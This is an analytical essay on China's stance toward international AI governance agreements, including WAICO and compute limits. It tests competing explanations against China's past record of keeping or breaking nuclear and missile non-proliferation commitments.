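Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and it opposes using technological monopolies to hold other countries back. It also supports a risk-based system for testing AI and UN discussions about an international body to govern the technology. The initiative makes proposals but imposes no obligations. According to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, two of the initiative's principles form the groundwork for WAICO: respect for national sovereignty, and AI as a public good developed under the UN.

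China then took the same ideas to the UN. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI, sustainable development and national sovereignty that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 2024. China and Zambia also lead a group of eighty countries and UN bodies on building AI capacity, which gives China a ready audience among developing countries.

In July 2026 Xi became the first Chinese president to address Shanghai's annual World AI Conference in person, and he said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (Stanciuc, *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, 2026). He also urged countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others" and to prevent "new historical injustice in AI" (Xinhua, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*, 2026). The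 word "historical" connects unequal access to AI with the grievances that patriotic education teaches. Xi's offers of help included 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for thirty countries. He called for AI to stay under human control but announced no limit on what Chinese companies may build.

Beijing may have commercial motives as well as a desire for status. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, mention political and reputational benefits, but they also expect barriers for China's AI exporters to fall as its regulatory approach spreads. A government that cared only about growth might therefore also train foreign officials and promote Chinese models. Commercial motives don't explain the complaints about injustice and about one country's security as well, since a customer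 in Kenya can use a cheap model without hearing them.

Beijing may also want more than equality. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that China's 2017 development plan aimed to make the country the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, and argues that Beijing now wants to set the rules for using AI. If so, Beijing asks for equal treatment partly because it is behind, and might insist on it less if Chinese companies took the lead. Washington might then become more interested in shared rules.

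### What WAICO requires of its members

Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that no major Western democracy signed. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November. By 9 November the organization had 38 founding members, and a foreign ministry spokesman quoted by the Chinese business outlet Yicai said China had been the first to ratify.

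Those numbers are a diplomatic success for Beijing, since as recently as May Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institutions it was proposing. But joining a body that offers training and technology doesn't mean accepting China's views on how to govern AI, and Basu expects many of these countries to keep working with Europe and the United States.

The legal scholar Magliveras (2026) reviews the agreement article by article and describes few firm obligations. Members pay annual contributions on a scale adapted from the Universal Postal Union's. To leave, a member must give at least a year's notice and settle what it owes. Most of the other provisions describe what the organization will do, such as matching countries that need AI services with countries that supply them, aligning technical standards and sharing good practice. The organization has two organs, a Council,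 which makes decisions, and a Secretariat. The agreement covers only civilian AI, and Magliveras describes no duty to report accidents, submit models for testing or limit training, and no provision for verification.

WAICO could become more demanding. The Council may set up subsidiary bodies, and Magliveras thinks the organization might issue binding rules without a new treaty. China has no veto under the voting procedure he describes. The Council seeks consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision. With 38 members the quorum is 26, so 18 votes could in principle overrule China. In practice, members that rely on Chinese models and training have good reasons not to outvote it.

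Members might also have little interest in trying. Veronika Blablová, one of three experts who comment in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Central European think tank CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly combines what China already does with individual countries. She observes that it treats AI safety and governance largely as a matter of spreading AI capabilities to states that lack them. A member government that wants access to better models would gain nothing by pressing for limits on them.

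WAICO therefore supports the status view's claim that Beijing will spend money and its president's time to win recognition. It is weak evidence on whether Beijing would also accept a real constraint to win it, because the founding agreement hardly constrains anyone.

### What the theory predicts for each kind of agreement

The status view predicts that Beijing will look first at who wrote the terms and whether they apply equally. The table lists the terms that should matter most.

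| Kind of agreement | Terms Beijing should accept | Terms Beijing should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious incidents | Both sides report the same kinds of incident | China reports to Washington and hears little back |
| Stated principles | A text open to all states, preferably through the UN | A text that a small Western group wrote and others may only sign |
| Shared testing before release | The same tests for American and Chinese models, with Chinese experts helping to design them | American testers decide whether Chinese models are safe |
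| Limits on training or computing power | One ceiling for every country | A freeze that keeps each country at its current level |

This view differs most from the performance view on statements of principle, about which the performance view predicts little. Such a statement lets China be seen helping to write the world's rules, so this view predicts that Beijing will put real effort into the wording and the place of signing.

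Beijing's response to limits on computing power would depend largely on how negotiators define equality. Suppose American companies can do training runs four times as large as any Chinese company can. Freezing both countries at their current levels would preserve that gap, so the status view predicts that Beijing would refuse, even if its leaders were frightened of uncontrolled AI. A single ceiling at the current American level would immediately stop American companies from doing larger runs and let Chinese companies catch up. Beijing should like that, but Washington probably wouldn't. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China make agreement harder, because even a shared ceiling can look like a fixed American lead if China can't buy the hardware to reach it.

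The theory is less clear about agreements between Beijing and Washington alone. Such an agreement would treat China as one of the world's two AI powers, a form of recognition that no UN vote can give, but it would also leave out the developing countries whose equality China says it defends. Someone could cite either a bilateral deal or a UN treaty as evidence for the theory, so a fair test needs a narrower prediction. The most useful one is that Beijing will refuse any obligation that binds China but not the United States, whatever the forum.

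The status view implies that Beijing would object to unequal inspection but not to inspection as such. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre would be a reminder of the privileges foreigners held in China in the nineteenth century, unless Chinese inspectors had the same access to American data centres. Beijing should find it easier to accept international inspectors who visited both countries equally often. If it refused even that, a wish to keep secrets would explain the refusal better than concern about status.

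### Does status buy more than a signature?

Critics of the status view can reply that governments are praised when they sign, while compliance comes later and mostly out of sight. A government that cares about its image could therefore sign and then cheat in secret. AI makes this easy, since a data centre running a training run that breaks a limit can look from outside like any other busy data centre.

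Johnston accepts part of this. By his definition, social influence changes what a state does in public without changing what its officials believe. But he points out that a government seeking praise without sacrifice would sign only agreements that barely constrained it, and the test ban, for example, limited China's ability to develop new warheads. A public promise also makes a rule harder to break later, because a government that has accepted praise for keeping the rule looks hypocritical if caught breaking it. Taking part in negotiations also changes the government. China had few arms control specialists in 1980, but by the late 1990s it had a community of them in its ministries, armed forces and weapons laboratories, and some had come to believe in the agreements they worked on.

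This is a good answer for breaches that other countries can detect. For hidden breaches, it depends on the specialists, who may lose an argument with the military or never learn what a company is doing. The status view therefore predicts better compliance when outsiders can detect breaches, so verification matters more than it would if China's leaders believed in the limits themselves.

Johnston's evidence also comes from a period when China was a newcomer to institutions that others had built, and had to seek approval from governments that wanted it to accept restrictions. WAICO gives China a different audience, which it helped assemble and which mostly wants training and cheap models. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes the Shanghai conference as a pitch for global AI governance and cooperation. If Beijing can get the recognition it wants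 there, criticism from countries that want limits on AI will put less pressure on it than Johnston's cases from the 1990s suggest.

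## The view that power and secrecy matter more than legitimacy

The performance and status views both assume that Chinese leaders judge an agreement by how it affects their legitimacy. A sceptic could reject this assumption for either of two reasons. Relative power may matter more, so that a government that is behind signs any agreement that requires it to give up little, then leaves once it catches up. Or the Party may stay in power by controlling information and the army, so that outside scrutiny threatens it regardless of what the public thinks.

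### Why a weaker state might sign and later leave

*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the American free-market think tank R Street, advises Washington to talk to Beijing about AI but sign nothing. It bases this advice on two historical cases. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of five naval powers. It appeared to work for about a decade, until Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and went on to build without limits. By then the other navies had planned their fleets around the treaty. In the second case, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme despite the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and the governments that obeyed the convention did not know they were falling behind. R Street expects compliance with an AI agreement to be at least as hard to check, because AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage.

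A weaker state can support a limit in good faith and still abandon it later. A government gives up nothing by accepting a limit that its own companies can't yet exceed, so the weaker state has reason to support one that mostly restrains the leading state. Once the weaker state has caught up and could pull ahead, its interests change because the limit now restrains it too. A treaty that nobody can enforce then gives it little reason to stay.

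The naval case is less one-sided than R Street suggests. Japan had to give two years' notice, so the tonnage limits lapsed for everyone at the end of 1936. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five that Britain and the United States each had, and in 1934, before Japan left, its negotiators demanded an equal limit for all three. Someone who thinks status decides can therefore cite this case too. A limit that lasts fourteen years may also be worth having if those are the most dangerous years.

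### How far behind China is

The United States has far more computing power than China. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the writer Dan Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's capacity and that the gap is still widening. He thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one.

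The gap between the best models is smaller and harder to measure. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some weren't public, which makes it harder for a company to train for them. On one of the non-public tests, which involves rewriting software in a different programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.

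Newer figures look better for China. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis also ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world, three points behind the best American model, according to 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*. DeepSeek came second in the firm's cybersecurity test. Three months earlier, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, British and American government testers had given the previous Kimi model 32.2 percent for hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models. These tests measure different things, so the change doesn't show that China closed most of the gap in three months.

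The prediction depends on how Chinese leaders measure their gap with the United States. If they look at computing power, they will probably accept a high ceiling on it, because their companies won't reach that ceiling for years. If they look at model rankings, they will probably refuse a slowdown, because it would stop them just as they were catching up.

Beijing refused Amodei's slowdown plan in September, calling it a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. Parrack unintentionally gives this suspicion some support. He argues that the United States can slow down without giving up its real advantage, computing power, which will increasingly produce faster research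 and more AI workers as the technology improves. If he is right, a pause in training combined with chip restrictions could leave China further behind than it is now.

The US government also rejected the proposal. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). When two governments with such different sources of legitimacy refuse the same proposal, rivalry is a simpler explanation than anything particular to the Chinese Communist Party.

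### Chip controls that need no Chinese signature

The United States can also hold China back without its agreement. It bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent such chips in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to close this route, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.

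"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, whereas the largest American data centres use hundreds of thousands of AI chips. So Washington already has a rough equivalent of naval tonnage, at least for hardware. But this measure covers only a company's computing capacity, not how the company actually used it.

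The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Their understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions came from the same trip. This fits the power argument well, because Beijing accepted a principle that required it to give up almost nothing, while Washington tightened restrictions that hurt China a lot. A government that cared most about equal treatment would have had good reason to withhold its agreement that week, although a deal with an American president also brings recognition.

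Beijing's chip policy also supports this view. The H200 is the best chip that Chinese companies may buy from Nvidia, and Bessent said that they had placed few orders for it, according to AsiaOne. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that Beijing restricts Nvidia purchases because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. A government that needed quick economic results would be unlikely to accept less computing power now to depend less on a rival later.

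### Why inspectors might threaten the Party whatever the public thinks

According to the secrecy argument, if people stopped believing in the Party's right to rule, it could stay in power only by controlling what they hear and keeping the army obedient. In June 1989 the army obeyed and the Party survived, while several Eastern European governments that didn't use their troops lost power later that year. The list experiments described earlier suggest that fear still keeps many people from protesting.

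Suppose international inspectors visited a large data centre outside Beijing. They would want to count the chips, which might reveal some that a company had smuggled in. They would ask who used the machines, and the customers might include the army or the police. They would then write a report that the Party couldn't edit. These problems would remain even if Chinese inspectors got the same access to data centres in Virginia and the Chinese public wanted the treaty.

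Some of the best evidence against this argument concerns the army. In *Political Legitimacy and the People's Liberation Army*, a study from the American research organization RAND, Heath, Wang and Zheng (2025) compare the Party's claims with the public's response in three periods, and argue that the Party's basis of legitimacy has affected how its army fights. Under Mao, faith in him and in communism helped poorly equipped troops fight stubbornly in the Korean War. That faith had faded by 1979, when the army did badly against Vietnam. Deng Xiaoping then based the Party's claim on prosperity, and the army went into business, which made it more corrupt. Xi relies on nationalism, attacks on corruption and a promise to protect lives. Heath and colleagues think this has made the army more professional but has also made leaders reluctant to start a conflict that could kill many people.

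If they are right, Chinese leaders must consider what the public will bear before using force, so "whatever the public thinks" is too strong. But China hasn't fought a war since 1979, so the judgement about Xi's army rests on peacetime signs such as training and discipline. The finding is also limited to mass casualties. Hiding a military data centre kills nobody, and the public would probably never hear of it, so leaders could fear casualties and still turn away every inspector.

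### Can a theory of legitimacy be wrong?

Sceptics can also return to the objection that theories of legitimacy fit any outcome. An analyst can say that Beijing signed a limit on training to protect the public or win recognition, or that it refused because it needed growth or resented the terms. Heath and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about both the types of legitimacy and how to measure it, and their three types don't match Zhao's. They also think the Party's basis of legitimacy is stable for only about ten years at a time, and that another change is probably near or already under way. An analyst could therefore explain any failed forecast by saying that the basis had just shifted.

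The power argument has the same weakness if its supporters judge how burdensome an agreement is only after seeing whether China signs it. They can then call everything China signs easy to accept and everything it refuses too burdensome. The secrecy argument is easier to refute, since a single inspection of the right site would count against it.

The table lists what would count against each view.

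| View | Observations that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Economic results and public safety | Beijing refuses quick, cheap tests that would prevent accidents in China, or keeps a limit through a recession although it brings no benefit at home |
| Status and equal treatment | Beijing accepts a duty that binds China but not the United States, or refuses the equal terms it asked for |
| Relative power | Beijing keeps a limit after Chinese companies could use their freedom to overtake American ones |
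| Secrecy | Beijing lets foreign inspectors into a site that the army or security services use, and lets them report freely |

Most of these observations would still have more than one possible explanation. For example, Beijing might keep a painful limit because it feared American sanctions, which would support the power argument. A cleaner test would use two offers that restrict and reveal the same things but differ in who wrote them and where governments sign. The power and secrecy arguments both predict that Beijing would answer the two offers the same way. If it accepted the UN's version and refused Washington's, status would have made the difference.

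### Democracies refuse inspectors too

Even a firm Chinese refusal might be weak evidence of how China is governed. In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add the verification it lacked. By 2001 they had a draft under which governments would declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to some chosen at random, and face investigations if another member accused them of cheating. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that the visits wouldn't catch a determined cheat but could expose the country's defences against germ weapons and its drug companies' trade secrets. Weeks later, journalists revealed secret American biodefence projects that inspectors might well have asked about.

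A Chinese official could use almost the same words about AI. Data centres, like biological laboratories, do civilian and military work with the same equipment, and they hold commercial secrets. If an elected government refused intrusive checks for these reasons, one-party rule isn't needed to explain why China might refuse them too.

The comparison has limits, because the United States has accepted inspectors elsewhere. Under a 1987 treaty, Soviet officials visited American missile bases and American officials visited Soviet ones. Missiles are easy to count, and each side badly wanted to see the other's. China, too, has both admitted and refused inspectors. It is therefore more useful to explain which checks a government accepts and on what terms, since a single refusal doesn't show whether the government was protecting its legitimacy or just being cautious.

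### What power and secrecy predict for each kind of agreement

Both sceptical arguments predict that Beijing will accept incident notification, because it restricts nobody and gives China warnings in return. They differ from the performance view over compliance. The performance view predicts openness when a foreign attacker is to blame, whereas the secrecy argument predicts silence even then if the report would reveal a weakness in a Chinese network, and no reports at all about military systems.

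Beijing should sign stated principles readily, and its military planning shouldn't change as a result, though outsiders couldn't confirm that.

The two arguments lead to different predictions about shared testing. A country that is behind can learn a lot from seeing how the leader tests its models, so the power argument predicts that Beijing will join if the Americans share methods and results. The secrecy argument predicts that Beijing will keep foreign testers away from unreleased models, and especially from models the army uses. It applies less to models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, because anyone can download and test these models, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 on rented cloud servers.

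The power argument predicts that Beijing would accept a limit on training or computing power set well above what China can reach, but refuse a freeze at current levels. The status view predicts the same first response, so only China's later behavior would distinguish the two. If Dan Wang is right that Chinese chips need another decade, even a purely self-interested government might keep to a high ceiling for much of that time. It would be most likely to leave once it had enough chips, since it already builds power stations much faster than the United States, and electricity might then put it ahead in an unrestricted race. A shorter agreement with a fixed date for renegotiation would therefore be more realistic than a permanent one.

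A government that thinks mainly about power would allow inspections to verify a commitment if it expected to learn more than it revealed. One that thinks mainly about secrecy would refuse them at any sensitive site, even on equal terms. Both arguments imply that Washington should rely on checks that don't need Beijing's consent. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, for instance, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing power.

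### Three points on which the views part

The views differ on when China keeps promises that are hard to keep. On the performance view, it keeps them while they bring benefits at home, and on the status view, it keeps them where others would notice a breach. On the power view, it keeps them until it has caught up, or for as long as another government can punish it for breaking them, as Washington tried to do over missile exports. The best test is promises that became hard to keep only after China had made them, because all the views can explain why China would keep a promise that was always easy to keep.

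The three views also make different predictions about inspectors. The performance view predicts that China will admit them if the visits are quick and useful, and the status view predicts that it will if other countries admit them too. The secrecy argument predicts that neither condition will be enough at a sensitive site. Past inspections can test this only where the site mattered to the army or to the Party's control of information, since letting foreigners into an ordinary factory reveals little.

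The hardest disagreement to settle is whether China's conduct on AI follows domestic needs or the balance of power. In testimony to a US congressional committee, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers and companies concentrate more on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than on a race to human-level AI. He attributed this both to a shortage of computing power and money and to Beijing's own priorities. The shortage of money shows in companies' spending plans. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at a Hong Kong forum on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, rejected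 calls for a slowdown, saying "Development is paramount". He could have meant jobs and factories, or catching up with the United States.

Chinese policy will be easier to interpret if the shortage of chips ends. If Beijing then still puts factories ahead of the largest training runs, its priorities were mostly domestic. A rush into ever larger models would suggest that it had held back only because it lacked chips. If its interest in agreements grows after a serious accident in China, with no change in the American lead, that would favour the performance view. If it grows after an American breakthrough, with no accident, that would favour the argument from power.

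## Nuclear and missile agreements: what China accepted and what it kept

China made most of its nuclear and missile promises between 1988 and 2004, when it was far weaker than the United States and needed American markets and technology. Several later became harder to keep because relations with Washington soured or the armed forces wanted something a promise ruled out. Those promises are the most useful for telling the three views apart.

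Scholars explain the promises in different ways. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, argues that American rewards and penalties did much to change Chinese policy. Johnston stresses China's concern for its image. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, a University of Maryland paper, argues that China changed its position when its leaders believed the other nuclear powers were beginning to accept Chinese ideas about security.

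Medeiros's account is closest to the power view. Gallagher's is harder to place, because a government that wants others to adopt its ideas cares about its standing but also judges how dangerous those others are.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and sales to Iran

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire them, and the five promise not to help them. China refused to join until 1992, objecting that the two classes of membership discriminated against developing countries.

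Joining did not require China to give up any warheads, but it restricted what Chinese firms could sell. In the early 1980s, these firms had exported nuclear material without international safeguards, and China had given Pakistan's weapons programme what Medeiros calls direct and extensive assistance.

Medeiros (2001), in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, thinks China's isolation after 1989 explains little more than the timing of its decision to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the decision looks like part of a bargain. Washington had made membership a condition for carrying out a 1985 agreement on civilian nuclear trade. China announced its decision in August 1991 during a visit by Japan's prime minister, the first by the leader of a major industrial democracy since the killings of June 1989. But Chinese officials had begun debating membership in the late 1980s, as the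 American-Soviet arms race slowed and developing countries dropped their own objections to the treaty.

Gallagher agrees that American technology wasn't enough. She points to the 1985 declaration by Washington and Moscow that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which sounded to Beijing like its own view that nuclear weapons are only for retaliation. Large cuts in American and Soviet missiles followed. So even Gallagher, who stresses bargaining, gives it a smaller part here. By 1992, staying out would also have separated China from the developing countries whose interests it claimed to defend.

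China's compliance was poor at first. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan ring magnets, parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, for use at a site outside international safeguards. American intelligence found out, newspapers reported the sale in early 1996, and Washington threatened sanctions. In May China promised not to help any unsafeguarded site in any country, and the Clinton administration later said China had kept that promise, according to Gill and Medeiros in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*.

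China gave up more over Iran, although the treaty didn't require it to. Iran was a member and international inspectors had found no violation, so China could legally sell it reactors, but Washington objected. China cancelled the sale of a research reactor in 1992, citing technical reasons, though some observers thought it wanted to protect its trading terms with the United States. In 1995 it called off the sale of two power reactors. At a summit in October 1997 it gave Washington a confidential written assurance that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and it dropped plans for a plant to make the uranium gas used in centrifuges.

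In return, the United States put the 1985 trade agreement into effect. Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that their leaders had acted mainly to improve relations, because China's nuclear industry could already get technology from Russia, France and Canada. Medeiros notes that many senior leaders saw the summit as the real return to normal relations after 1989. China therefore gained some recognition from the deal as well as trade. It also left itself room to resume the power reactor sale, which its officials described as suspended and the Americans called cancelled.

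### The test ban

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Gill and Medeiros describe it as the first multilateral agreement in which China capped its own weapons under verifiable conditions. The treaty came at a bad time for the Chinese armed forces, which were moving from large missiles in fixed silos to smaller ones on mobile launchers and needed lighter warheads for them.

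China also had little test data. By Gallagher's count, China had carried out 46 nuclear tests by 1996, the United States 1,030, and the Soviet Union and Russia 715. Weapons designers rely on such data when they alter a warhead but can't test it. Experts at China's weapons laboratory and in its army said that ending tests would slow or prevent the development of new designs, including warheads small enough for several to fit on one missile. Those experts had an interest in making the loss look large, but China had in fact carried out far fewer tests.

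Most of the pressure came from countries other than the United States. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, all near the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, complained about environmental damage. Japan froze its grants to China in 1995. It considered freezing its much larger loans too but never did. After China signed, Japan opened talks on a new loan package worth about $5.3 billion. France finished its last series of tests in January 1996, which left China as the only country still testing while negotiators worked on the final text.

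China held its last announced test that July and began a moratorium. It said the decision was partly a response to the appeal of countries without nuclear weapons. China also gave up several negotiating positions, including an exemption for nuclear explosions in mining and construction, and compromised on the conditions for inspections.

Johnston had not expected this. Using evidence up to autumn 1995, he predicted that China would cooperate enough to look good but would not accept a complete ban in 1996 if that held back its weapons. Gallagher cites the failed forecast as evidence against the idea that China was free riding on other countries' restraint. China's decision also fits the theory of social influence that Johnston developed later.

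Her own explanation is that Chinese leaders thought they were entering a safer period. They concluded that China could deter an attack without more tests, that the superpowers were moving towards smaller arsenals, and that a responsible power should respond. But India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, and the US Senate voted against ratifying the test ban treaty that autumn. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. China had good reason to fear such defences because its nuclear force was small.

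China carried out no announced nuclear test in the decades after its promise. If hope had been the main reason for the promise, China should have lost interest in keeping it. Concern for its image explains the restraint better, because seismometers around the world would have detected a large explosion, and China would again have been the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers still testing. A government guided by power might also have stopped if it feared that the United States would resume testing and learn more from each test. But Washington had no plans to resume in those years, so the continued moratorium is some of the best evidence for the status view.

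Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which can't take effect until both do, along with several other countries. Gallagher reports that China promised to ratify as soon as the United States does, which is the equal treatment that the status view predicts. The promise also carries little risk for China, because the US Senate shows no sign of approving the treaty.

### Missile exports

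Under American pressure, China repeatedly made promises about missiles, but the behaviour of Chinese firms changed much less. Most of the dispute concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven Western countries set up in 1987. Its members agree to restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of the parts and equipment for making them. China did not help write the rules and is not a member.

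| Years | American pressure | Chinese promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–88 | A freeze on relaxing technology sales to China | No more Silkworm anti-ship missiles for Iran | China helped Iran build its own version |
| 1991–92 | Sanctions over missile sales to Pakistan | To follow the regime's original guidelines | Washington concluded that M-11 missile parts had reached Pakistan |
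| 1993–94 | New sanctions over the M-11 | To export no missiles above the regime's limit | Chinese firms went on supplying parts and production help |
| 2000–02 | A finding that called for sanctions, which Washington waived | To help no country develop nuclear-capable missiles, and to publish export rules | Washington sanctioned another Chinese firm in 2001, and China published the rules in August 2002 |

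The M-11, a short-range missile that China developed for export, was the hardest case. Chinese officials said that it couldn't fly 300 kilometres with its normal warhead, so the guidelines didn't cover it. The Americans answered that it could with a lighter one. In 1994 China accepted the American reading, that the guidelines cover any missile able to carry a 500-kilogram load at least 300 kilometres. By then, according to American intelligence, complete M-11s were already in Pakistan. China denied it. American officials said the evidence didn't meet the legal standard for sanctions over complete missiles, so Washington never imposed them.

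Outsiders nearly always learned of these sales from American intelligence. The Americans had satellite photographs of Silkworm missiles being loaded onto ships at Chinese ports and of the same ships arriving in Iran, but China still didn't publicly admit the sale. Medeiros describes a pattern in which Beijing denied a transfer, sometimes admitted it reluctantly, and then possibly changed its policy.

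Some of the sales broke no promise. China had accepted the regime's guidelines but not its annex, the detailed list of parts and materials that members control. Chinese companies could therefore sell Iran gyroscopes, machine tools and test equipment while saying that China was keeping its word. They also helped Iran make a missile with a range of 180 kilometres, well below the limit, although some of what Iran learned could help it build larger ones. Gill and Medeiros concluded in 2000 that the firms were selling aggressively without technically violating any Chinese commitment.

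The 2002 rules closed much of that gap by requiring exporters to get a licence and publishing a control list close to the annex. A few years earlier, Chinese officials had claimed to have an internal list but refused to show it to American negotiators. Publishing a list let other governments judge China's exports against it and gave Beijing a legal basis for punishing companies. That fits Taisu Zhang's idea that the Party is comfortable with written rules that bind those below the top leadership. China applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members did not admit it.

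Sales of parts continued. In 2023 and 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese firms that it accused of supplying Pakistan's long-range missile programme. By then such sanctions had little effect on Beijing, and Medeiros had warned in 2001 that their credibility was probably shrinking.

### The Suppliers Group and the Chashma reactors

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an association of countries that export nuclear technology. Its members may not sell reactors to a country that doesn't put all its nuclear sites under international safeguards, unless it is one of the five recognized nuclear powers. Pakistan has a weapons programme outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the rule covers it. *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents the country's entry into the group in May 2004 as part of its record of joining every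 relevant body.

Membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group threatened China's valuable relationship with Pakistan, where it was building power reactors at Chashma. The other members accepted that China could finish the second reactor, which it had agreed to supply before it joined. In 2010 China confirmed that it would build a third and a fourth, arguing that an older agreement with Pakistan covered these as well. American officials disagreed and said China needed an exemption from the whole group. China never got one, but both reactors were running by 2017. Work on a fifth began at the end of 2024.

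Other countries could learn about this without secret intelligence, because a nuclear power station is impossible to hide. The reactors are under safeguards, so the immediate danger is smaller than it was with the ring magnets. But China stretched an exception to its promise until the promise no longer stopped the sales it was most likely to affect. Public criticism didn't change China's mind, which counts against the idea that it keeps promises wherever others can see a breach.

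Defenders of the status view can answer that the rule had already lost much of its authority. In 2008 the group exempted India, which also has nuclear weapons outside the treaty, after the United States pressed hard for it. Beijing could reasonably ask why its own partner didn't deserve the same exception. The exemption makes China's decision easier to justify, but China had strong reasons to build the reactors anyway, because Pakistan helps it balance India and the sales gave its nuclear industry a foreign customer.

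### When the seller is a company

Beijing has often been able to say that a company acted alone. In the ring-magnet case, Washington acknowledged that it lacked evidence that Chinese leaders had approved the sale. The explanation is plausible for the early years. In the 1980s the government told its ministries, including the nuclear ministry, to set up trading companies and earn more of their own money. Gallagher writes that the government then lacked the motivation, knowledge and legal authority to control these companies' exports. Gill and Medeiros describe further confusion after reorganizations in 1998 and 1999, when it was unclear which office had to approve which sale.

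Most of the sellers were state-owned, so ownership doesn't settle who was responsible. How Beijing responded once it learned of a sale is more informative. In early 1998 the United States quietly told China about an illicit export of nuclear-related chemicals to Iran, and Chinese officials investigated and cancelled the deal. If Beijing could stop that deal, it could probably have done more about the missile parts that Washington complained about for years.

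Medeiros found that Chinese officials widely regarded some of their export promises as political commitments that depended on relations with Washington. When the United States planned missile defences that might protect Taiwan, Chinese missile exports to Pakistan and Iran seemed to grow. It is hard to prove that Beijing ordered the increase, but tolerating company sales let it retaliate without openly breaking its word.

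The same doubt would arise if a Chinese AI company exceeded a compute threshold. Washington would learn more from what happened to the company afterwards than from Beijing's first denial.

### A growing arsenal and no promise to limit it

For decades China kept a small nuclear force and presented this as proof of its restraint. In 2019 Gallagher wrote that China had not yet begun a major build-up. Two years later independent analysts using commercial satellite images found about 300 missile silos under construction in the deserts of northern and western China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the arsenal at more than 600 warheads, and the Pentagon thinks it could pass 1,000 by 2030.

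China's arsenal is still a small share of the world's warheads, which Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate at 12,187 in *World nuclear forces*. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. The build-up breaks no numerical limit, because China never agreed to one. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, but all five recognized nuclear powers can be criticized on that point. The build-up mainly shows that China's earlier restraint, which no agreement required, ended when its leaders wanted a larger force and could pay for it.

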